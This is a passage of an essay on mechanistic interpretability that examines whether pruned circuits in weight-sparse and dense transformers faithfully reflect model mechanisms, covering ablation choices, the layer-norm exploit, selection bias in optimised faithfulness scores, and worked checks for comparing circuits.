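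After training, they looked for the number of nodes at which a circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. Two other steps helped the circuits reach that target. They tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each, and reported that the early results were poor and the later ones dramatically better. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to fit the task, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

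On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. Size here mainly means the number of edges, so part of this difference may come from the sparsity itself, since a sparse model has far fewer weights between any given set of nodes. Learning the masks also gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the largest gradient attributions, at every target loss.

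The smallest circuits are easy to read. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark.

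When Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model running, task performance dropped severely. The model therefore relies on something in the circuit, but the circuit may still be incomplete, as {h₁} showed.

### The admission and the defence

Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which they divide into two requirements. The first is that swapping two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing should not affect performance. They tested this by allowing each node only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. The second is that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it had on the training data without affecting performance. Mean ablation is a weaker test because it uses only the average value. In early experiments, they found the full requirement much harder to satisfy.

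Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is less of a problem than critics think. The developers of causal scrubbing objected that it can put a model in an abnormal state, change its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply that an abnormal state matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than it helps. Unpredictable effects may add noise and lower the scores, but they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To guard against missing something important, they also remove the circuit from the full model.

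They also think mean ablation gives more complete circuits than resampling from a matched prompt. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The matched prompts give the variable different types but the same name, so resampling leaves the information about the name intact. The circuit can then omit the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt, although the model needs them to look up the type. Averaging over the training data removes this information, so the circuit has to include those components.

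This last argument is convincing. The claim that abnormal states usually do harm is weaker, because it applies to typical sets of ablations, and a learned mask doesn't choose a typical set. Training selects for a better score, so it could find a set that improves the score even if only one in a billion did. A mask that gives a much smaller circuit than attribution may have located the mechanism more precisely, or it may have found one of these unusual sets, and we can't tell which from the circuit's size and loss.

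### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

In 2026, Jacob Drori examined this possibility in a LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained his own sparse models on short stories, used nearly the same pruning algorithm, and mostly replicated the main results. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of his three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

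Drori then gave the algorithm a task that the model had no reason to be able to do. After a prompt such as "when leo went home," the model normally continues with "he" or "she". He changed the right answer to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these prompts right. The normal task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, and he found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more. But 30 nodes is still a very small circuit, and it produces behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

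The model presumably represented the gender of the name, so the search only had to find nodes that connected this information to two arbitrary words. A search that minimised KL divergence from the full model would have rejected the result, because the full model doesn't give those answers. The experiment is therefore strongest as a case against optimising task loss. It shows that a small circuit with a low task loss is weak evidence about how a model works.

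Earlier research had found that masks can perform well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. One commenter doubted that this was a problem, arguing that a search through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but we can still learn from the shape of a real one. This is a fair defence of circuits in general, but it doesn't help a researcher who has only the search result and wants to know whether the model itself uses that circuit for the task.

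For the normal pronoun task, the algorithm found a circuit that used a different mechanism from the full model's. In the full model, an attention head at the end of the prompt attended strongly to the name. The circuit kept none of the nodes that compute where to attend, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit could still identify the gender because the value nodes it kept were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt therefore gave almost the same information as attending to the name. Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the model does.

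Some nodes also changed their meaning, and he gives three examples. In the circuit for a simplified version of IOI, one node was negative on female names and close to zero elsewhere, while in the full model it was positive on male names and close to zero elsewhere. This change is fairly mild, since the node was higher for male names in both cases. The other two are more serious. At the end of the prompt, another node in an IOI circuit tracked the gender of the first name, but in the full model its value there didn't depend on the first name. A third node identified questions in its circuit but not in the full model.

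The most serious failures occurred on simplified IOI prompts with two names of the same gender, where some circuits picked the pronoun of the opposite gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts, while others generalised properly. Depending on the random start, a researcher could therefore get a circuit that agreed with the model or one that gave opposite answers, and could not tell which from the training loss.

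### The layer-norm exploit

A circuit can reach a low loss with few nodes through layer normalisation. The network divides the residual stream's values by their overall size before a layer reads them, and again before computing the logits. This normally keeps the signals in a steady range, but in a circuit it can amplify whatever is left after pruning.

For example, suppose the residual stream in the full model has a size of 10 just before the logits, and its component in the direction of the right answer is 2. After normalisation, this component is 2/10, or 0.2. Suppose the circuit keeps only a quarter of the nodes' contribution to the right answer, so the component falls to 0.5. If pruning has also removed most of the unrelated signals and the stream's size has fallen to 1, the normalised component is 0.5/1, or 0.5. The circuit then favours the right answer two and a half times as strongly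 as the full model does.

Drori found that the stream was smaller in the pruned models. To block the exploit, he ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the sizes it divided by, and divided by the same sizes in the circuit. In the example, the circuit's component would then be 0.5/10, or 0.05, and the circuit would have to recover more of the missing nodes to match the model. Freezing the normalisation led to much larger circuits for the same loss.

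Freezing had a mixed effect on faithfulness. It gave circuits that did better on the same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice of settings might explain a poor set of results. He still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it doesn't fix the problem by itself.

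Gao and colleagues apply a fitted scale to the final logits, which could have a similar effect because it can enlarge a signal that is too weak. Freezing the normalisation would not prevent this.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's results concern the pruning algorithm, and he says they have little bearing on whether training sparse models is a promising idea. A better search might find faithful circuits in the same models, and these might still be smaller than the ones in dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a method that doesn't depend on pruning, testing whether individual weights make sense across the whole training distribution.

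The results also don't transfer directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits for the same loss. Zero ablation probably makes the layer-norm exploit easier, since a node at zero adds nothing to the size of the stream, while a node at its mean may still add something. He says in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although even matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes. His choice of ablation is an example of the same problem as the optimised mask, because both were selected to improve the score.

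Gao and colleagues also have some evidence that does not depend on pruning. They predicted from their bracket circuit that the full model would fail on long lists, and it did. In the string-closing circuit, one part of the attention calculation seemed constant, so they fixed it at a constant in the full model, which raised the training loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Deleting the attention channel's signal raised it by 0.000147. These checks support the circuits they interpreted by hand, but the circuits behind the 16-fold average mostly lack such support. Drori's results give good reason to doubt that average until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search.

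To measure what his circuits had missed, Drori ranked the nodes in the full model by how much the loss rose when he ablated each one, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects that they only keep the activations in their normal range. Leaving them out might then be harmless, so he isn't convinced that the measure is a good one.

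### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems there. With a large enough graph, a search can get almost any result from very few nodes by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel. The suggested remedy is to leave some of the nodes outside the circuit on, in random or deliberately harmful combinations, instead of ablating them all at once, and to require the circuit to work every time.

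In the three-component model, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*'s approach would multiply the omitted components by random numbers r₂ and r₃ between 0 and 1. The output of {h₁} becomes

x + r₂x − r₃x

and the error is (r₂ − r₃)x. If the two numbers are independent and uniform, the average squared error is one sixth of x². Ordinary ablation sets both to zero and finds no error. An adversary, meaning an optimiser that looks for the most damaging combination, would set r₂ to 1 and r₃ to 0. The output is then 2x, and the squared error is the whole of x².

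The difference grows when a circuit omits many small components. Suppose it omits 50 components that each add 0.1x and 50 that each subtract 0.1x. With independent random scaling, the errors largely average out, and the typical error is about 0.3x. An adversary can switch on all the components that add and none that subtract, for an error of 5x. This may help explain why parameter decomposition researchers, including Bushnaq and colleagues, moved from random ablations to adversarial ones.

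An adversary that can choose a new combination for every prompt may make even a faithful circuit fail, by getting small, meaningless fluctuations in the omitted nodes to add up. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts. The circuit {h₁} would still fail under this restriction, because leaving h₂ on and h₃ off doubles the output on every prompt.

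The commenter adds that this kind of ablation makes it unnecessary to freeze layer normalisation. This is plausible, because the layer-norm exploit works only when the unrelated signals are absent, and this ablation would bring them back in unpredictable amounts. But Drori doesn't test the idea on weight-sparse models in his post. He proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

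Another option is to choose the circuit by one measure and test it by another. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because the method for pruning the graphs doesn't directly minimise the loss, but he says this needs checking. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also select by attribution. They approximate a trained model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which splits it into paths with few connections each. They rank the paths by attribution on one set of prompts and keep the top k. On separate prompts, they measure how much of the behaviour survives when they mean-ablate all the other paths, and how much disappears when they ablate the selected ones.

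Their circuits reached the same fidelity targets on both tests with fewer active connections than the alternatives, in models up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. These scores are harder to inflate than those of a trained mask because the ranking doesn't reward combinations of paths that cancel. However, {h₁} passes the same two tests, so they can still miss a wrongly omitted path if another omitted path cancels it.

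## Whether to optimise an imperfect measure openly

If a search can exploit the score it optimises, researchers could stop optimising scores, or they could keep optimising them openly so that anyone can see what the search rewards and look for its mistakes. Several researchers have made parts of the case for open optimisation, but nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

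1. No available measure tracks internal faithfulness well enough for researchers to trust it alone.
2. Every procedure that returns a circuit applies some criterion, whether or not anyone states it.
3. Other researchers can recompute, attack and replace a stated score, but they cannot do this with an opaque criterion.
4. Tests that the search did not optimise can reveal the damage from optimising a flawed score.

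The conclusion is that researchers should optimise a stated score and publish its flaws.

Distrust of existing measures has the most support. Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' methodological choices as well as the circuit. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in their circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. The closest source on unstated criteria is Mueller and colleagues, who complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. They also set up a leaderboard with fixed definitions, which puts into practice the idea that scores should be public.

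*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* supports the last premise, because Drori found the damage with tests that his search had not optimised. But he concludes, more cautiously, that optimising only for smaller circuits and lower loss will probably produce appealing but misleading explanations, and he wants a better measure before anyone optimises again.

### Degrees of openness

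The most open procedure is to state an objective for the whole circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* does this by treating circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. Given the model, the prompts and the type of ablation, anyone can compute the objective for the published circuit and check whether another circuit scores better on it.

An attribution threshold is also public and computable, but it applies to edges one at a time. Anyone can confirm that an edge ranks among the top 300, though someone has to choose that number. The ranking doesn't show that the 300 edges work well together, because, as Edge Pruning objects, it ignores which other edges are present.

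A researcher's sense that a circuit looks right is the least open criterion, because nobody else can compute it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching from matched prompts made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". They could also name a part the circuits lacked, the one that copies a variable's name to the end of the prompt. Other researchers can check for that part, so the hunch led to a criterion they can use too.

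### What selection does to a score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has proposed judging interpretability research by its results on proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review, broadly supports the proposal but applies Goodhart's law to it, warning that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal.

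This can happen without any cheating. Suppose many circuits all have a true quality of 0.80, and each one's score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Whoever picks the highest score picks the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overstatement is

0.05 · E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 circuits and 2.51 for 100. The best of 10 therefore scores about 0.88 and the best of 100 about 0.93, so they overstate their quality by about 0.08 and 0.13.

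Selection can still be worthwhile. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 circuits scores about 0.18 above the average. Half of that is error and half is real, so the chosen circuit is about 0.09 better than one picked at random. A researcher can therefore optimise the score to find a better circuit, then discount the score to correct for the error.

The result is much worse when a few circuits have very large errors. Suppose one circuit in 10,000 scores 0.5 too high because the components it omits happen to cancel. A random search through 100 circuits has about a 1% chance of including one of these, while a search through a million will almost certainly include one and rank it above every ordinary circuit. The larger search is the better comparison for a learned mask because gradient descent, though it doesn't sample circuits at random, moves towards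 higher scores through an enormous number of possibilities.

Scoring the chosen circuit again on new prompts removes only some of the error. The score will drop if the circuit happened to suit the prompts used in the search, but it will stay high if it depends on omitted components that cancel on every prompt. Mueller and colleagues' leaderboard has a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. This guards against circuits that merely suit the public prompts, but it can't detect a cancellation that also occurs on the private ones.

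### Whether the score carries enough information

A measure that nobody should trust on its own may still be worth optimising, but only if better circuits tend to score higher. Otherwise the score is uninformative, and publishing its flaws would not make it useful.

There is some evidence that output scores carry information. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, KL divergence under resampling misranked only 3.7% of pairs of altered reference circuits across the 14 tasks. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in pretrained models, and 1,138 of the 4,787 in the InterpBench models, involved a loss of at least five percentage points in held-out behaviour.

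The score was less reliable for circuits from real searches, perhaps because those circuits were closer to one another in quality. A score can be good for rejecting badly damaged circuits but poor for choosing among decent ones, which is what an optimiser needs it for late in a search.

Held-out behaviour is itself an output measure, so the claim that the score also predicts internal faithfulness in a model like GPT-2 small is an assumption. The assumption is reasonable because damaging a circuit's mechanism usually damages its outputs too.

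### Having a criterion and optimising it

Every procedure almost certainly applies some criterion. A researcher who traces a circuit by hand must have some reason to keep one head and drop another, even if the reason is only that the circuit now seems complete. But it doesn't follow that every procedure optimises its criterion as hard as training a mask does.

Edge attribution optimises the measure openly but only lightly, because it never compares whole circuits. A researcher can therefore publish the criterion and also limit how strongly the search optimises for it. The argument is incomplete if it allows only a choice between optimising in public and optimising in private.

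### What openness makes possible

Stating a criterion precisely has helped researchers find its faults. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* could construct counterexamples to completeness and minimality because Wang and colleagues had published formulas for them. The verbal definitions sound reasonable, and the problems appear only when someone works through the formulas. Miller and colleagues released a software library with many types of ablation and several search methods, which makes it much easier to recompute other people's scores.

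Drori's replication is probably the best example. Because Gao and colleagues had described their pruning algorithm, he could write his own version and use the nonsense task to test what would satisfy the objective. Rerunning the search from different starting points also showed him how much the result depended on chance, and nobody can rerun a researcher's judgement that way.

But a circuit chosen by an opaque method can still be criticised. Wang and colleagues used a good deal of judgement to find the IOI circuit, and it has become one of the most heavily tested circuits in the field. Others could test it because the paper lists its heads and the positions where they act. Outsiders can't reconstruct how many alternatives the researchers considered, though, so they can't estimate how much selection inflated the score. It is useful to be open about both the circuit and the search, but the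 argument gives a reason only for being open about the search.

A public score also attracts competition. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't keep one scoreboard for understanding and another for intervention, because "the metric one eats the other". The essay criticises the use of proxy tasks in safety research, but the same worry applies to circuits. Researchers can easily report a leaderboard position, but showing that a node has changed its meaning takes work and gives no single number.

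Mueller and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Reusing the same tasks can lead a field to optimise for a narrow set of prompts, so two of their benchmark's four tasks are ones researchers had rarely or never studied. That should slow the problem, but researchers may still treat a higher score as a better explanation.

### Whether other tests can find the damage

Drori's tests worked because they differed from his training objective, either by using unfamiliar prompts or by comparing the circuit's internal signals with the full model's. A circuit that has only learned to lower the loss won't necessarily pass these tests.

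Tests that resemble the objective are much less useful. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, all three output measures sometimes gave the worse circuit a better score. Among altered reference circuits in the pretrained models, the three measures shared 5,809 such mistakes, and in 2,378 of them the higher-scoring circuit was worse by at least five percentage points. The researchers computed all three scores from the same runs, so any distortion from the replacement values could affect all of them, which makes their agreement closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

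Tests on unfamiliar inputs also have limits. In an online discussion of replacement models, Georg Lange describes two models that both multiply arbitrary numbers perfectly. One could use repeated addition while the other uses the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every new pair of numbers, so he doubts that faithfulness is the same as generalising to unfamiliar inputs. He still thinks such a test might be worth trying on real language models.

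A test also loses value when researchers use it to choose circuits. If someone keeps training masks until one passes on the same-gender prompts, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass by the first mask would have been. Researchers can reduce this problem by holding back some tests until they have chosen a circuit.

The fourth premise therefore holds for the kinds of damage that somebody has thought to test for. Drori tried same-gender prompts because he could see two obvious ways to solve the task. For a less familiar task, the wrong solution may not be obvious to anyone.

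### Whether indirect methods are more faithful

The main objection to the argument is that methods that don't optimise the loss may give more faithful circuits. Drori expects this of attribution graphs but did not test it. He suggests looking for graphs that make badly wrong predictions about unseen prompts.

The selection example partly supports this. If nobody chose a circuit for its overall score, selection hasn't inflated that score, so 0.85 from an attribution circuit is more credible than 0.85 from the best of 100 masks. But the attribution circuit isn't necessarily better, because attribution has its own errors, such as ranking a backup component low when it matters only if another component fails. No search exploited these errors, but they can recur every time someone runs the method.

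For attribution graphs, optimisation also happens earlier, when researchers train the transcoder. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah (2025) points out that many algorithms can sort the same list, and asks why a transcoder should learn the same mechanism as the model. He writes that he had underappreciated how radical it was to move from modelling a network's representations to modelling its computation.

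Careful pruning can't correct a graph if the transcoder already has the wrong mechanism, as happened with the toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

This problem doesn't arise when researchers apply attribution directly to the original model's heads and MLP layers. In that setting, integrated gradients gave the most dependable circuits on held-out behaviour, which mildly supports Drori's expectation. Nobody seems to have compared attribution circuits and learned masks on internal faithfulness in a realistic model, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

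### When tuning hides the objective

Even when a paper states its objective, readers may not know what the researchers selected for. Gao and colleagues give a short objective, but they tuned eight settings, including the size penalty and the learning rate, over 256 runs for each model and task. If those runs had been independent, with an error of 0.05 in each score, the best run's score would have overstated its quality by about 0.14. The real figure could be higher or lower because the tuning program used earlier results to choose later settings.

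After training, Gao and colleagues searched for the number of nodes that just reached the target loss, which sometimes differed a lot from the number training had produced. They also recalibrated the final logits and, in the circuits they interpreted by hand, removed nodes that the algorithm had left in. The published circuits therefore depend on these later steps as well as the stated objective.

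The paper describes these steps and lists the starting values for the tuning, so another researcher can criticise each part of the procedure, even though it is complicated. The procedure would have been opaque if the paper had given only the formula and the best result. Papers should therefore report the number of runs, the spread of their scores, the score before recalibration and any manual edits. The spread matters most, because reporting only the best run would have hidden the disagreement among Drori's circuits.

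### Optimising one score and judging by others

A compromise is to optimise a stated score and then judge the result by other tests. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tries this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that rank highest by integrated gradients. At each step it removes some edges or stops. Its faithfulness score is

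f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed. A perfect match scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. The reward for each step is the change in

(1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the target, set to the score of the 3,000 starting edges. Removing 30 edges adds 0.01 to the first term. Once f is below the target, the removal pays only if f falls by less than 0.002.

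Khadka trained one program on 12 behaviours, four versions each of IOI, greater-than and docstring. He then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, keeping the most faithful of a few attempts. Another 80 rounds of training on each new behaviour gave smaller circuits. The last column of the table shows how many of the components named in earlier studies the frozen program's circuits included.

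| New behaviour | Edges, frozen program | Edges, after more training | f, after more training | Known components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 0.995 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 0.937 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 0.957 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 0.943 | 9 of 9 |
| Country and capital | 753 | 650 | 0.892 | no published circuit |
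| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 0.933 | 3 of 3 |

Khadka's contribution is a learned pruning procedure that works on behaviours the program hadn't seen. After 200 rounds, programs trained from scratch on those behaviours still had circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. Khadka doesn't claim that this is the best way to find a circuit. At a target of 0.9, greedy search found smaller circuits on nine of ten behaviours, and on IOI it needed 211 edges, compared with the program's 1,123. Selecting edges by attribution took far less compute.

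Khadka recognises that a circuit can have a high score because it exploits the reward, and applies three checks for this.

The necessity check removes the circuit from the full model. For all seven behaviours, f fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the model depends on something in each circuit. But the check uses the score that the program trained on, and it removes at least 480 edges at once. Removing one essential edge, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, might alone cause this drop. The check also can't detect a missing component, so {h₁} would pass it.

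The specificity check replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size, which scored 0.00 for every behaviour. This check again uses the score the program was trained on, and a random circuit is a weak baseline because 480 edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 will usually lack some connection that the task requires. Khadka also compares the learned circuits with the same number of top-ranked edges, which is a harder test, and the learned circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. This is better evidence that the program learned something beyond the ranking, but it doesn't show that the program's circuits are closer to the model's mechanism, because the program was trained to raise f and the ranking was not.

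The last check, whether the circuit contains the components people had found by hand, is the only one independent of f. Khadka takes passing it as a sign that the circuits capture the actual mechanism. But these circuits are large enough to include most heads by chance. Each head in GPT-2 small is at one end of at least 412 edges, so a random set of 480 edges would include about six of a given head's edges on average and would miss the head entirely only about 0.2% of the time. If one edge is enough for a head to count as found, a random circuit would do about as well as the learned ones. The paper doesn't report how many other heads the circuits contain, which would show whether they single out the known ones.

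Khadka reports the results of all three checks only for the circuits from the frozen program. The simple syllogism circuit lost three quarters of its edges during the extra training, and he gives no results for the smaller version. He also describes only one set of 20 prompt pairs per behaviour, with no separate prompts for testing.

*MechRL* makes a fair attempt to optimise one score and judge the result by others, but two of its three checks reuse the optimised score and the third is probably too easy. More demanding checks would use new prompts and a different kind of ablation, and would compare the circuit's intermediate values with the full model's.

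### A choice between two circuits

Such checks could settle the choice between two circuits, as in this example with invented numbers. A researcher studies prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" and has two circuits with 300 edges each. One is the best of 100 learned masks, and the other comes from a single run of edge attribution. At the end of the prompt, one attention head in the full model puts 70% of its attention on the first name.

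| Check | Learned mask | Attribution circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised faithfulness on the search prompts | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Normalised faithfulness on new prompts of the same kind | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| The same, with random subsets of the omitted edges left on | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Agreement with the model when both names have the same gender | 35% | 79% |
| The head's attention to the first name | 12% | 64% |

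The mask's lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04 on new prompts. Measuring this drop is better than subtracting a standard 0.13 for picking the best of 100 masks, because the masks may have differed in real quality. The mask still leads, so a researcher who only wants a small circuit that gives the model's answers on prompts like these should choose it.

The attribution circuit is the better choice for explaining how the model finds the pronoun. The mask's score falls sharply when some of the omitted edges are active, so the score depended on their absence. The mask also usually disagrees with the model on same-gender prompts, which suggests that it picks the opposite of the second name's gender. Finally, its head spreads its attention over the whole prompt, while the model's head attends mainly to the first name. This attention comparison is the most direct evidence of the three, and it takes little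 work because the researcher only has to record the head's attention in each run.

The attribution circuit still disagrees with the model on 21% of the same-gender prompts, so the researcher should present it as a partial account. If the mask had scored 0.90 with the omitted edges active, agreed with the model on same-gender prompts and reproduced the attention pattern, it would have been the better explanation, even though it was trained on the score. How someone found a circuit is a reason to test it harder, but it shouldn't outweigh the test results.

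If the checks had disagreed, the researcher could have taken the edges that only one circuit contains and ablated them in the full model. Those might include the edges that determine where the head attends. If removing them stops the full model from tracking the first name, a circuit without them is missing a step of the model's computation.

The researcher should publish both circuits, all five rows of the table and the scores of the other 99 masks. Choosing between two circuits also introduces selection bias, but only a little. With an error of 0.05, the higher score of two equally good circuits is too high by only about 0.03, and testing on a final set of unused prompts would remove the part of that bias that comes from the choice of prompts.
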